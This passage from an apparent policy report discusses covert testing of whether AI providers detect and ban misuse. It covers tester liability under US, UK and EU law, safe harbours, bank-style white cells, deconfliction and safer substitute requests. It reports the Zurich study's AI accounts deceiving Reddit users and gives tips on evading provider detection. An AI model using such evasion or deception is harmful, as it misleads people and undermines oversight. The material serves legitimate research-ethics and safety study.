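The policy guides federal prosecutors' decisions without changing the law. The department could withdraw it, state prosecutors don't have to follow it, and it has no effect on a provider's right to sue. Another federal law, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, lets companies sue people who bypass technical protections on copyrighted works. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research on generative AI, partly because it thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own services rather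 than from section 1201.

### X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

In 2023 Elon Musk's social media company X brought a contract claim against CCDH, the campaign group behind *Fake Friend*, for collecting posts automatically in breach of X's terms. CCDH had used the posts in reports criticising X for leaving hateful content and disinformation online. X sought tens of millions of dollars for advertising it said it had lost.

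A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X was trying to punish CCDH for what it had published. X hadn't sued for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false, and it couldn't use a contract claim to recover losses caused by advertisers' reactions to them. The Knight First Amendment Institute and three other organisations had argued in a brief that companies should not be able to use contract claims to punish criticism. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and the ruling's value to other researchers depends on the outcome.

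Even if the ruling stands, it mainly limits what a company can claim for the damage a critical report does to its reputation. It doesn't make it lawful to ignore a website's terms, and a provider could still sue for costs that the test itself caused, such as staff time.

Those costs may be small. In the scam example, the provider flagged 51 covert accounts. At $60 an hour, reviewing them would have cost $3,060 if each took one hour and $6,120 if each took two. The difference could also matter under the CFAA, because a company that sues under it usually has to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Courts disagree on whether the cost of reviewers' time counts if nothing technical was damaged. Researchers would still be wise to keep the test as small as the statistics allow.

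### The British law and the proposed defence

Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* is potentially harsher on testers than the CFAA. The Act makes it an offence to use a computer to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if whoever controls it hasn't consented to access of that kind.

A provider consents to customers using its chatbot, but it may not consent to a customer using it for a test that its terms forbid, and someone who has read those terms will find it hard to claim ignorance. In *DPP v Lennon*, a 2006 case about a related offence in the same act, the High Court held that a company did not consent to about five million emails meant to disrupt its server just because it accepted email. A few scam requests a day are very different, and prosecution seems unlikely, but Britain has no equivalent of *Van Buren* to rule it out.

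UK cybercrime law also has no special defence for researchers. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports that a British officer told one researcher not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Researchers replied that nobody can insure a business or instruct staff based on that assurance.

In February 2026 the opposition proposed requiring ministers to review the need for a statutory defence, as TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) records. The government had already promised such a defence in December 2025, and in May 2026 it announced that it would reform the Computer Misuse Act through a National Security Bill, according to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*. The CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for reform, still refers to the bill as forthcoming in its account of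 a later House of Lords debate.

The planned defence would do almost nothing for AI testers. People briefed on it told The Record that it would cover only scanning of internet-connected systems, and only by British nationals with a particular professional accreditation, which about 300 people hold. They would have to do the work personally and stop as soon as they found a vulnerability, but an enforcement test has to continue after the first failure. The Home Office says it is still refining the proposal.

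The same reforms could create a new risk for covert testers. The government also plans Cybercrime Risk Orders, which could restrict what suspected offenders do before there is enough evidence to prosecute them. The orders are due in late 2027 or early 2028, according to *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026). A tester who looks like a criminal could in principle face such an order while the police work out who they are.

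### Researcher access in the EU

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a legal right to request data from very large online platforms and search engines. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated as very large. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, and study systemic risks or how well companies reduce them. Article 40 also gives a wider group of researchers access to data that is already public on those services.

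A popular chatbot qualifies only if it meets the law's definition of a platform or search engine, or is part of a service that does. A chatbot built into a designated social network could be covered. OpenAI has reported far more than 45 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search feature.

Even for a designated service, Article 40 gives researchers access to data, not permission to open fake accounts and break the rules. Its provision on public data is also of little use, because conversations with chatbots are private. But an approved researcher could request records of flags, bans and linked accounts. Combined with a lawful test, these records could supply details that an outsider can't see, such as the date of the first flag.

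EU law is more lenient than British law on breaches of terms. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires countries to criminalise intentional access that infringes a security measure. Its preamble adds that breaking terms of service should not by itself lead to criminal liability. But each country has its own version of the offence, so testers still need local legal advice.

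### One tester with an invented name and a lawful card

Suppose a researcher opens a chatbot account under an invented name that belongs to no real person. She pays for it with her own card and follows the scam script for 28 days. She never sends the messages to anyone.

| Exposure | Her position | What would make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | She breaks the terms on sign-up and testing, but the provider's loss is probably small | Running many accounts or disrupting the service |
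| Computer misuse | Probably lawful in the US while her account is open, and uncertain in Britain | Returning after a ban or an order to stop |
| Fraud and identity | A weak case, because she pays and impersonates nobody | Using a real person's identity, a stolen card or a forged document |
| Content requested | Probably lawful, since the messages are harmless and she doesn't intend to use them | Asking for working malware, terrorist instructions or illegal images |

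Testing under an invented name carries a small risk of committing fraud. In Britain, fraud by false representation requires dishonesty and an intention to gain money or property, or to cause someone else to lose it. A researcher who pays full price probably intends neither the gain nor the loss. Someone who used an invented name to collect free credits would be at greater risk.

American law is stricter about lies when the victim loses no money. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of contractors who won public work by lying about their suppliers. It ruled that wire fraud doesn't require an intention to leave the victim financially worse off, so having paid for the service is not a complete defence. The lie must still be important to the deal and aimed at obtaining money or property. It is unclear whether a chatbot's answers count as property, and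 a prosecutor would have little reason to test the question in a case like this one.

The researcher should stop if the provider asks for proof of identity. Until then she has only typed a name into a form, but to continue under that name she would need a false document, which can itself be a crime in both countries.

Laws on content depend heavily on the topic. In Britain, collecting information likely to be useful to a terrorist is an offence, though academic research and journalism can be a reasonable excuse. Having material for use in fraud is an offence only if the person intends someone to use it that way. Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly asking a model for certain material, especially images and video, can be illegal even for red teamers. Laws on sexual images of children generally make no exception for a tester's good intentions. The lawyers who reviewed Meta's prompts for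 WIRED found no illegal solicitation in their sample, but that doesn't show that Meta complied with its rivals' terms.

She could reduce most of these risks by using her real name. The test would still be covert, because a provider's staff wouldn't recognise most people's names, though a famous jailbreaker would have to hire someone less recognisable. Findley and colleagues used real companies and true statements in their bank study for similar legal reasons. A real name also makes the result easier to interpret. If she invents a name that doesn't match the one on the card, the provider may ban her for the mismatch, and she could mistake this for detection of the scam requests.

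### The proposal for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue, prosecute or ban researchers who test in good faith under stated rules. Longpre and colleagues divide it into two commitments. In a legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue, treats the research as authorised under the CFAA and waives the terms that forbid it. In a technical safe harbour, it promises to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise the researchers' accounts.

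The researchers must also respect other people's privacy, avoid disrupting the service, report vulnerabilities promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Prompt reporting would reveal a covert test to the provider while it was still under way, so the rules would have to let testers report at the end of a fixed period, unless they find something dangerous enough to justify stopping the test.

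Companies often reserve the right to decide who has acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic both kept "final and sole discretion" over this in their security research policies. Longpre and colleagues consider it essential to remove that discretion, because a company could otherwise withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings embarrassed it. They acknowledge that their proposal covers only civil claims. Protection from criminal prosecution would need a law or a statement from prosecutors.

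OpenAI added some research on model safety to its safe harbour after seeing a draft of the proposal, although the scope remained ambiguous. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluations.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms, and support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them. According to HackerOne's guidance, a company can't decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, or remove protection retroactively. Protection starts when the research begins, not when the researcher submits a report.

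This would help covert testers, but it has important limits. Adoption is voluntary, and HackerOne names Anthropic as a customer but doesn't say that Anthropic has adopted the AI framework. A company that adopts it doesn't have to expand the list of systems open to testing. The framework covers attempts to bypass safety measures, but it is unclear whether it covers signing up under a false name or returning after a ban.

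### Why a promise not to ban would spoil the test

A technical safe harbour, which protects researchers' accounts from bans, makes sense for a study of jailbreaks because a ban would only interrupt the work. A covert enforcement test is meant to measure whether the provider bans the tester, and it can't do so if the tester has this protection or an exemption like OpenRouter's.

HackerOne's announcement offers protection from lawsuits but doesn't mention bans. That suits an enforcement test, because the provider can promise not to sue the tester and still ban them as quickly as it bans anyone else. Researchers who need uninterrupted access could see the omission as a gap.

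Testers need protection that begins after they are banned, because a provider that doesn't know who they are can't exempt them beforehand. Longpre and colleagues have proposed that companies offer appeals and reinstate researchers they have wrongly penalised. A provider could adapt this by publicly promising not to sue covert testers who follow certain rules, and to restore their ordinary accounts after the test.

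One objection is that real misusers would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues recognise that it is hard to tell the two apart without notable costs to the developer. The British government reportedly fears that a broad defence in its own reform would give malicious actors legal cover.

Registering tests in advance would answer much of this objection. A university or another independent body could hold a sealed record of each tester's identity, accounts, script and dates, and open it to the provider when the test ends. Suppose a provider bans 10 testers and 1,000 fraudsters, and all the testers and 100 of the fraudsters appeal, saying they are researchers. Without registration, the provider's staff would have to assess 110 claims, only 10 of them true. With registration, they could reject the 100 claims that have no matching record.

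A fraudster might register just for the legal protection. The independent body would therefore have to check who applicants are and approve a narrow script, and the protection would cover only what the script allows. Someone registered to request messages posing as an invented bank would have no defence for sending one to a real victim. Longpre and colleagues suggest a comparable arrangement in which universities or non-profit organisations approve researchers and answer for misuse of the access they grant. The provider can trace that access to the organisation through its keys, so a covert test would have to hide this link from the provider until the test ended.

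Protection after the fact leaves testers less certain of their position than an exemption does. They may lose an account for weeks, and the provider may dispute whether they followed the script. The police, who aren't bound by a provider's promise, may also become involved before anyone opens the sealed record. Some public bodies have legal powers to test under a cover identity, but a university researcher is protected only as far as the provider, the prosecutors and the law on the requested content each allow.

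## Who must know about a test, and how is real enforcement kept undisturbed?

During a covert test, the provider's staff might send the police to an operator's home, or warn the public about a wave of fraud that came only from test accounts. Someone has to prevent this without telling the staff about the test. Banks have the same problem when they hire people to attack their computer systems without warning the employees who defend them.

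Their solution is threat-led penetration testing, in which testers use real attackers' methods on a bank's live systems under strict rules. The Bank of England has run such a scheme, CBEST, since 2014. The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes a similar framework, TIBER-EU, which authorities across the EU can adopt. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires many important financial firms to run these tests, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets technical standards for them based on TIBER-EU. The largest banks must run a test at least every three years, according to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

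### Who knows about a test at a bank

TIBER-EU calls the white cell a control team. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) recommends making it as small as possible. It includes a team lead who runs the test day to day, a senior executive who settles disputes, and a few specialists who know the systems under attack. If another company runs some of those systems, a trusted contact there may join too.

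The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* usually allows one specialist per system to know about a test. The regulator must approve every change to the list of people who know, and the bank being tested must immediately report any suspicion that someone else has found out.

The bank's directors, the testers and the supervising authority also know about the test. No one else is told because, as the European Commission explains, security staff who expect a test would be more alert than usual. If the bank improperly tells its security staff, the authority may refuse to certify the test.

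Secrecy can fail before a test starts, because many security professionals know one another. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) therefore recommends that testing companies use a code name for the bank while preparing their bids.

The ECB's estimates for each phase add up to about 410 to 950 hours of work for the team lead and 250 to 530 for each other member, spread over roughly 60 weeks.

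### From threat intelligence to joint replay

When a bank is tested, an outside company first studies who might attack it and how. The team lead then chooses at least three scenarios, of which at most one may be based on an imagined future threat. For an AI provider, an outside company could do this research using published threat reports, because the provider's own threat analysts, the obvious choice, are among the staff under test.

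The attack lasts at least 12 weeks, and the testers report to the control team and the authority at least once a week. If the testers get stuck, the control team may give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so they can test the next defence. An enforcement test should rarely use leg-ups, because restoring a banned account, for instance, would hide the result researchers want to measure.

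The control team can pause or end the attack at any time. If an employee discovers it, the team proposes a way to continue in secret and needs the authority's approval to go ahead. As a last resort, the testers and defenders can finish the exercise together.

After the attack ends, the team lead tells the defenders that it was a test. The testers submit their report within four weeks. The defenders then match each step of the attack with what they detected and the log entries that show it. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, both sides go through their actions together, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). The bank must also submit a repair plan that gives the cause of each weakness and names who is responsible for fixing it, details that TSA's early process often left out.

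In the scam example, a joint replay would let reviewers explain why the provider banned only 24 of the 46 covert violators it had flagged.

### Two testers in an Iowa courthouse

Testers who enter buildings usually carry an authorisation letter, which states what they may do and whom to call if someone stops them. TIBER-EU relies mainly on contracts and written approvals, and also recommends safeguards such as getting the bank's formal consent before testers try to get past its physical security.

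In September 2019, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn of the security company Coalfire entered the Dallas County courthouse in Iowa at night. The state's court administration had hired Coalfire to test the security of court buildings. The men set off an alarm and showed their authorization letter to the sheriff's deputies who responded. The deputies reached the state's contacts, who confirmed the job, but the sheriff had the men arrested. The county owned the building, and nobody had told county officials about the test.

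Prosecutors charged both men with burglary, reduced the charge to trespass, and dropped the case in January 2020. The testers sued over the arrests, and in January 2026 the county agreed to pay them $600,000. The settlement did not resolve whether the state could authorise a break-in at a county building. State officials had also said they never intended the test to include forced entry, so the client and the testers disagreed about what the contract allowed.

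An authorisation letter only covers what its signatory has the right to permit. An AI provider can permit testers to break its own rules, but other parts of a test may need someone else's agreement:

| Part of the test | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Breaking the provider's usage policy | The provider |
| Sending requests through a reseller or cloud platform | The provider and that company |
| Testing identity checks that another firm runs | The provider and that firm |
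| Withholding a report that the law requires | The provider cannot authorise this |

Operators should have a letter too, even though they work from home. It should give two telephone numbers that someone answers at any hour, in case the police visit an operator about a violent message. As the Iowa case shows, the police may still make an arrest even after they confirm a letter, so stopping the alert before it reaches them matters more.

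### A white cell at an AI provider

Five people could cover the main jobs:

| Member | Job |
|---|---|
| Test lead from outside the enforcement team | Runs the test and holds the list of accounts |
| Senior executive | Settles disputes and can stop the test |
| Duty officer for outside reports | Checks alerts before they leave the company |
| Data engineer | Tracks where test data goes and later removes it |
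| Lawyer | Identifies reports the provider must make and permissions it lacks |

Each member needs a deputy or another member who can take over. A trusted contact at an outside moderation company might also have to join if that company's employees can report users directly.

None of the five should decide whether to flag or ban a test account. The duty officer's job is normally part of the enforcement system, so researchers should record the reviewer's decision to report an account before the officer sees it. The data engineer must avoid looking up the test accounts one by one, because colleagues might notice the searches. Exporting a whole category of records would attract less attention.

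An outside observer should also follow the test. In TIBER-EU, a test manager from the supervising authority can invalidate a test if the bank compromises its secrecy or quality. AI providers have no established equivalent, so a university or audit firm might have to take on this role.

### Checking an alert against a sealed list

Security teams use the term deconfliction for checking whether suspicious activity comes from a test or a real attacker. The simplest method is to ask the white cell, but staff can't ask about a test they don't know exists. A provider can solve this by making the check a permanent part of its procedures.

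Before the test, the white cell makes a sealed list of the test accounts and their operators. When a reviewer decides to report an account to anyone outside the company, the system automatically checks the account against the list. If it matches, the system alerts only the duty officer, who takes over the case without giving a reason. Otherwise, the report goes out as usual.

If the officer took over only test cases, reviewers would soon realise that a takeover meant a test. The officer should therefore also take over some real cases as part of normal quality control. Suppose the officer takes over 10 real cases and 2 test cases in a month. A reviewer who knew these totals would see only a 2 in 12 chance (about 17%) that a given takeover was a test.

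Staff must not be able to search the list, or they could enter account numbers until they found a match. Scrambling the numbers with a publicly known formula wouldn't prevent this, because an employee could scramble every customer's number the same way and compare the results. The white cell should keep the list, or the secret key that protects it, and log every query.

The check also has to be quick. If it fails or the duty officer doesn't respond within a few minutes, the reviewer should send an urgent report without waiting, because a spoiled test is much less serious than a delayed warning about a real attack.

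### When an alert is about to leave the company

The test partly measures whether reviewers decide to involve outsiders, so the white cell should let reviewers work until the last internal step. The ECB advises control teams to intervene only if an escalation would cause unwanted harm to the business or involve outsiders who should stay out of it, for example through a police report. In that case, the team lead should pause the test and deal with the report while revealing as little as possible.

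At an AI provider, the duty officer would hold back a police report about a test account and record that the reviewer had decided to send it. If the report has already gone out, the white cell should call the police immediately, explain the test and identify the operator. Secrecy no longer matters then, because officers may already be on their way to someone's home.

US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and a white cell can't waive that duty. If a test unexpectedly produces such material, the provider should stop that part of the test and report the material. If harmless text triggers a mistaken alert, the lawyer can help the duty officer decide whether the law requires a report.

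Test planners can easily overlook alerts to other companies. A provider might share the email address behind a suspected scam account with a payment company, which could then close the operator's personal account. The ECB lists information-sharing platforms among the outside contacts that a control team may need to block. If an alert has already gone out, the white cell must send a correction to every recipient and ask them to undo any action they took.

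### How test accounts distort the provider's records

Contamination happens when a provider treats test activity as real misuse and this distorts its records, statistics or detection models. The effect depends on how much test activity there is relative to real misuse.

Suppose a provider bans 10,000 real accounts a year and also bans 20 test accounts. The test accounts raise the total by only 0.2%. But if all 20 belong to a rare category with 50 real cases, they raise that category's count by 40%. Chance alone typically moves a count of around 50 by about 7 in either direction, so the extra 20 would look like a real surge. Managers might move reviewers away from more common kinds of misuse to deal with it.

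The distortion also depends on how well enforcement works. If the provider bans only 8 of the 20 test accounts, the category grows by 16%. Researchers therefore need to subtract only the test accounts the provider banned.

If twenty test accounts use the same script and invented bank, the provider could mistake them for an organised gang and publish a threat report about a group that doesn't exist. A white cell member should therefore check draft reports for test accounts. If a report can't wait until the test ends, the member can remove the affected case during ordinary editing.

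The test may affect training data most seriously. A test account can send up to three forbidden requests a day from day 0 to day 28, or 87 in total, so 20 accounts could send 1,740. If the 50 real accounts sent 15 each, or 750 in total, the test would supply about 70% of the examples in the category from only 29% of the accounts.

A classifier trained on these examples might learn to recognise the invented bank's name instead of the signs of a scam. It would then catch the same script more easily in the next test, and the provider would seem to have improved even if real fraudsters were as hard to catch as before. Researchers can reduce this problem by changing the bank's name and the wording in each round.

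### Removing the test data, and the cost to reviewers

A visible "test" tag on an account would reveal the test to reviewers, so the tags must stay on the sealed list until disclosure. The data engineer then adds them to every record connected with the accounts, including bans, complaints, threat reports and training examples. The provider also needs to remove the operators' names, devices and payment cards from its blocklists, or the operators may have trouble using the service later.

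Test data should be removed from live systems first. The ECB recommends that testers ideally wait until after the joint replay to do their technical clean-up, because the defenders may still need to examine the traces. An AI provider can remove test data from its training sets straight away and keep a separate copy for the replay.

A classifier keeps what it learned from a test example even after the example is deleted, so the provider has to retrain it without the test data, then compare the two versions on real cases that neither was trained on. If the classifier is retrained daily, as in Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical scheme, test data could affect decisions about real customers before the test ends. Removing the data later can't undo those decisions, so the provider should also review any bans that relied heavily on test examples.

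If the provider publishes its statistics before disclosure, it should later correct them. Ending the test before the reporting period closes is easier, provided the white cell can still remove the accounts in time.

Test cases also take reviewers' time from real ones. In the scam example, the provider flagged 51 covert accounts. Suppose its reviewers can handle 800 cases in four weeks and receive 760 real ones. The test brings the total to 811 and leaves a backlog of 11. This delays help for real victims and lengthens the time to ban that researchers are trying to measure. If the same test were spread over eight weeks, reviewers would receive 1,571 cases and could handle 1,600.

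Reviewers may also resent having spent hours on invented fraudsters. A TIBER-EU test has no pass or fail grade, and the joint replay is meant to help defenders learn. A provider should likewise avoid punishing individual reviewers for the results, especially if they missed an account because they had too much work.

### How large should the white cell be?

A larger white cell is more likely to have someone available who can stop a dangerous alert, but it also has more people who might reveal the test. Suppose each member has a 2% chance of letting the secret slip and can be reached 70% of the time, independently of the others:

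| Members | Chance that nobody leaks | Chance that nobody can be reached |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 0.2% |
| 15 | 74% | Almost zero |

Going from three members to five lowers the chance that the test stays secret by about four percentage points and makes it much less likely that an emergency goes unanswered. Going from five to fifteen lowers the chance of secrecy by another 16 or 17 points and adds almost no emergency cover. The percentages are invented, and real members may all be asleep at the same time, so a written rota is better than relying on the size of the group.

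A larger group may also have expertise that a small one lacks. The ECB's solution is for the team to bring in specialists, such as lawyers, only when it needs them and ask them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Five members with a rota, plus a few specialists on call, would probably be enough for the scam test. A test with violent personas would need better cover at night, because a false report could bring armed police to an operator's door. If the provider can't guarantee that cover, it should add another member despite the added risk of a leak, since it can repeat a leaked test with new accounts.

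## How far may testers go when the attempted misuse is real?

A white cell can stop a false report before it reaches the police, but it can't undo an answer the model has already given. This limits what testers can ask for. A serious request may produce dangerous material, break the law or hurt people unconnected to the provider, but a mild one may not trigger enforcement, so testers would learn little.

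Airport testers mostly avoid this conflict because they can carry an inert bomb, which a scanner should detect whether or not it would explode. A scam message from an invented bank is harmless in much the same way, but working instructions for a biological weapon are not, because the information itself is dangerous.

### Who could a test hurt?

A covert test can do five kinds of harm, and each needs its own precautions:

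- The output may be dangerous. If the model complies, the answer sits in the testers' files and the provider's logs, where someone could steal or leak it. The students in the DNA synthesis exercise even had physical fragments of a pandemic virus to look after.
- Testers may deceive or target outsiders, for instance by sending a scam message to a stranger.
- The provider may refer an operator to the police. Outside researchers have no white cell to intercept the report.
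- Reviewers may spend time on invented offenders that they needed for real ones.
- The work may distress the testers, as it did some of the Covalen contractors who posed as children in crisis.

Reducing one harm can increase another. For example, a tester who announces a plan to kill someone and then asks only for harmless facts avoids getting a dangerous answer, but the provider is more likely to report the tester to the police.

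### Flawed patches for the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs on most web servers. Anyone can propose a change to its code, called a patch, and maintainers review each one. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent patches that appeared to fix small problems but were meant to add subtle security flaws, to see whether the maintainers would notice. They called these patches "hypocrite commits".

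The Linux news site LWN, quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, reported that the researchers sent five patches from two sock-puppet accounts. One was an ordinary fix sent from the wrong account by mistake, and another failed to introduce its intended flaw. The maintainers accepted none of the other three, though not always because they had spotted the flaw. The study was therefore weak even as a measure of detection. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that a later review found that none of the flawed code had reached the main version of the kernel.

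The damage came mostly from lost trust. In April 2021, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, found patches from a separate Minnesota project suspicious and asked the community to stop accepting contributions from the university. The Linux Foundation's advisory board soon judged that these patches had been sent in good faith, but by then developers were rechecking the researchers' earlier work. The researchers' test had involved five patches, and it led to a review of hundreds. HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum* puts the university's bug-fix patches since 2018 at nearly 400.

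The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. In their open letter (covered in Phoronix's *University of Minnesota Linux "Hypocrite Commit" Researchers Publish Open Letter*), they explained that they hadn't asked for permission because the maintainers would then have watched for the flawed patches. That is a good reason not to warn the patch reviewers, but it doesn't justify telling nobody. One or two senior people at the Linux Foundation could have approved the test and kept it secret.

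The university's ethics board didn't prevent the problem. In a December 2020 clarification, the researchers wrote that they hadn't applied for approval at first because they didn't consider the study human research, and that the board later agreed and exempted it. Ethics boards usually ask whether a study collects data about individuals, so they can overlook a test of a review process, which uses people's time and trust without studying them. A board could exempt a covert test of an AI provider for the same reason. The university later called the project "inappropriately designed" in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021).

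### AI accounts in a debate forum

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum forbids undisclosed AI-generated comments. Researchers at the University of Zurich nevertheless posted more than a thousand of them from dozens of AI-run accounts to learn whether AI could change people's minds. The accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. For some comments, a second model guessed personal details such as the other user's age, gender and politics from their past posts, so that the model writing the comment could tailor its argument.

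eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* reports that the moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers emailed them, and that they told the forum in April 2025. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company had detected many of the fake accounts, but this hadn't revealed the study behind them.

An ethics committee at the university had reviewed the project in 2024. A university spokeswoman told Ho (2025) of the Washington Post that it considered one of four related studies that would use chatbots in online forums. The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. According to the moderators, the researchers then switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

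The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject's importance made it "crucial to conduct a study of this kind". The moderators disagreed that the experiment was necessary, pointing out that OpenAI had studied AI persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). OpenAI's method avoids deceiving anyone, but it can't show how people respond when they believe they are arguing with another person. The Zurich researchers were right that a closed test misses this, but they didn't need to invent an assault survivor to study it.

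Reddit banned the accounts and made what Lee called formal legal demands. The ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning, although it considered the risks minimal and the findings important. The researchers decided not to publish, according to a university statement in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), so the forum's users were subjected to a study that produced no published result. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias called the experiment unethical but argued that society still needs such experiments, done ethically.

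A chatbot test can be easier to justify than either study because the testers are talking to a model. They deceive the provider's staff, who can learn the truth afterwards. Outsiders become involved only if a message, post or report leaves the service.

### What can testers ask for instead?

Researchers can replace a dangerous request in four main ways, each of which makes the test less realistic:

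| Substitute | Example | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public information | The account states a harmful purpose but asks for facts found in any encyclopedia | Monitoring that looks for dangerous content |
| Invented hazard | The request concerns an imaginary organism that the provider has added to its list of threats | The model's response to a real hazard |
| Stopping early | The operator abandons the request before the model reaches the dangerous part | Enforcement that depends on completed or repeated violations |
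| Testers as victims | A consenting colleague receives the scam message and complains about it | The reactions of someone who doesn't know it is a scam |

The request for public information works as a test only if the stated purpose clearly breaks the provider's rules. Otherwise the provider can fairly object that it had no reason to act. Researchers should check this before the test by having someone who knows the policy, but not the expected result, review the script.

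Antivirus companies long ago agreed on a harmless test file that their products treat as malware, so customers can check that detection works without handling a virus. An AI provider could do the same with an imaginary organism, but its classifiers would need to recognise the organism as a threat, or they would treat the request as fiction. That requires help from inside the company, so outside researchers can rarely use this method for tests more technical than one involving an invented bank.

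Stopping early works for requests that become dangerous gradually. The operator can end the conversation when the model starts to comply, much as GAO's investigators refused delivery of the radioactive material they had bought. But the operator can't undo a complete answer that arrives in one message, so even the first request must be safe to answer in full.

Having testers play the victims can make a fraud test more realistic in one respect, because they can then complain to the provider. The testers should control both the sending and receiving accounts and keep using the invented bank. They also need to consider the companies that carry the messages, since an email service may block the sender or warn others about the message.

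Researchers can estimate how much a substitute distorts the result if the provider cooperates. Suppose the provider takes 50 dangerous requests that real violators have already sent and runs them through its monitoring without asking a model to answer them. The monitoring flags 45. It flags only 30 of 50 substitutes. In the covert test, reviewers ban half of the flagged accounts, so the ban rate for the substitute is

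0.6 × 0.5 = 30%

If reviewers banned the same share of accounts flagged for dangerous requests, the rate for those would be

0.9 × 0.5 = 45%

The second figure is probably too low, because reviewers are likely to treat a dangerous request more seriously than a mild one. It is still a better estimate than the 30%, and getting it didn't require anyone to produce a new dangerous answer.

### Why child sexual abuse material is a special case

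The usual substitutes for real misuse, such as inventing the victim or stopping early, don't work for sexual images of children. Inventing the child doesn't make an image lawful or harmless. AI-generated abuse images are already illegal to make, possess and distribute in the UK, according to the government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), and they often depict real children. Stopping early is unsafe because the tester can't be sure what the model will produce. Even a false alarm can take investigators away from a child who needs help.

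American testers risk prosecution even when they work for the company that made the model. Some states, such as Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their laws on possessing child sexual abuse material, but the exemptions don't protect testers from stricter federal law, as Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, told the publication that red teamers were working "with one hand tied behind their backs". She wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour, and compares the testers' position to that of security researchers before the Justice Department's 2022 policy on good-faith security research. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks for a safe harbour in state law, which would leave the federal risk in place.

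The UK has chosen to authorise particular testers. Under section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, ministers may make regulations that give authorised people a defence when they test whether technology can create prohibited material. The defence can cover offences involving indecent images of children, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Ministers can charge fees, attach conditions and make it a crime to break them. The section came into force on 29 June 2026, but a tester has no protection until ministers have made the regulations and authorised that tester.

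The candidate testers include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to the government announcement *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The government also plans to set up an expert group to help prevent leaks and support the testers' wellbeing, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025).

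It is unclear whether the scheme could cover a covert enforcement test. The Act defines testing by what the technology can create, and the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* describes checks on models before release. A tester who asks a live service for illegal images and waits for a ban is studying the provider's response as well as the model's abilities.

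The need for such tests may grow. The British regulator Ofcom finalised rules in November 2026 that would make platforms hosting user-shared content permanently ban adults found sharing this material, with some exceptions. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). Nobody can lawfully check compliance by posing as an offender and sharing real images. Platforms that match uploads against a list of known images could more safely add a harmless picture to the list and have a tester upload it. The white cell would have to block any outside report. The test would cover the automated match and the steps that follow from it, but not a reviewer's judgement of the picture.

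### A rule for deciding

The *Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2011) is a guide to research ethics for work on computer systems. The US Department of Homeland Security commissioned it after ethical failures in security research, according to Matthew Salganik's book *Bit by Bit*. It rests on four principles: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and limiting harm), justice, and respect for law and public interest. For a covert test, they lead to four questions:

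1. Have the people outside the provider whom the test would affect agreed to take part, and will the provider's staff learn about it afterwards?
2. If the model complied fully and nobody intervened, would the harm still be small, and is this the mildest request that could answer the question?
3. Do the testers and reviewers who bear the costs have support, and did the researchers avoid choosing people merely because they were cheap or easy to use?
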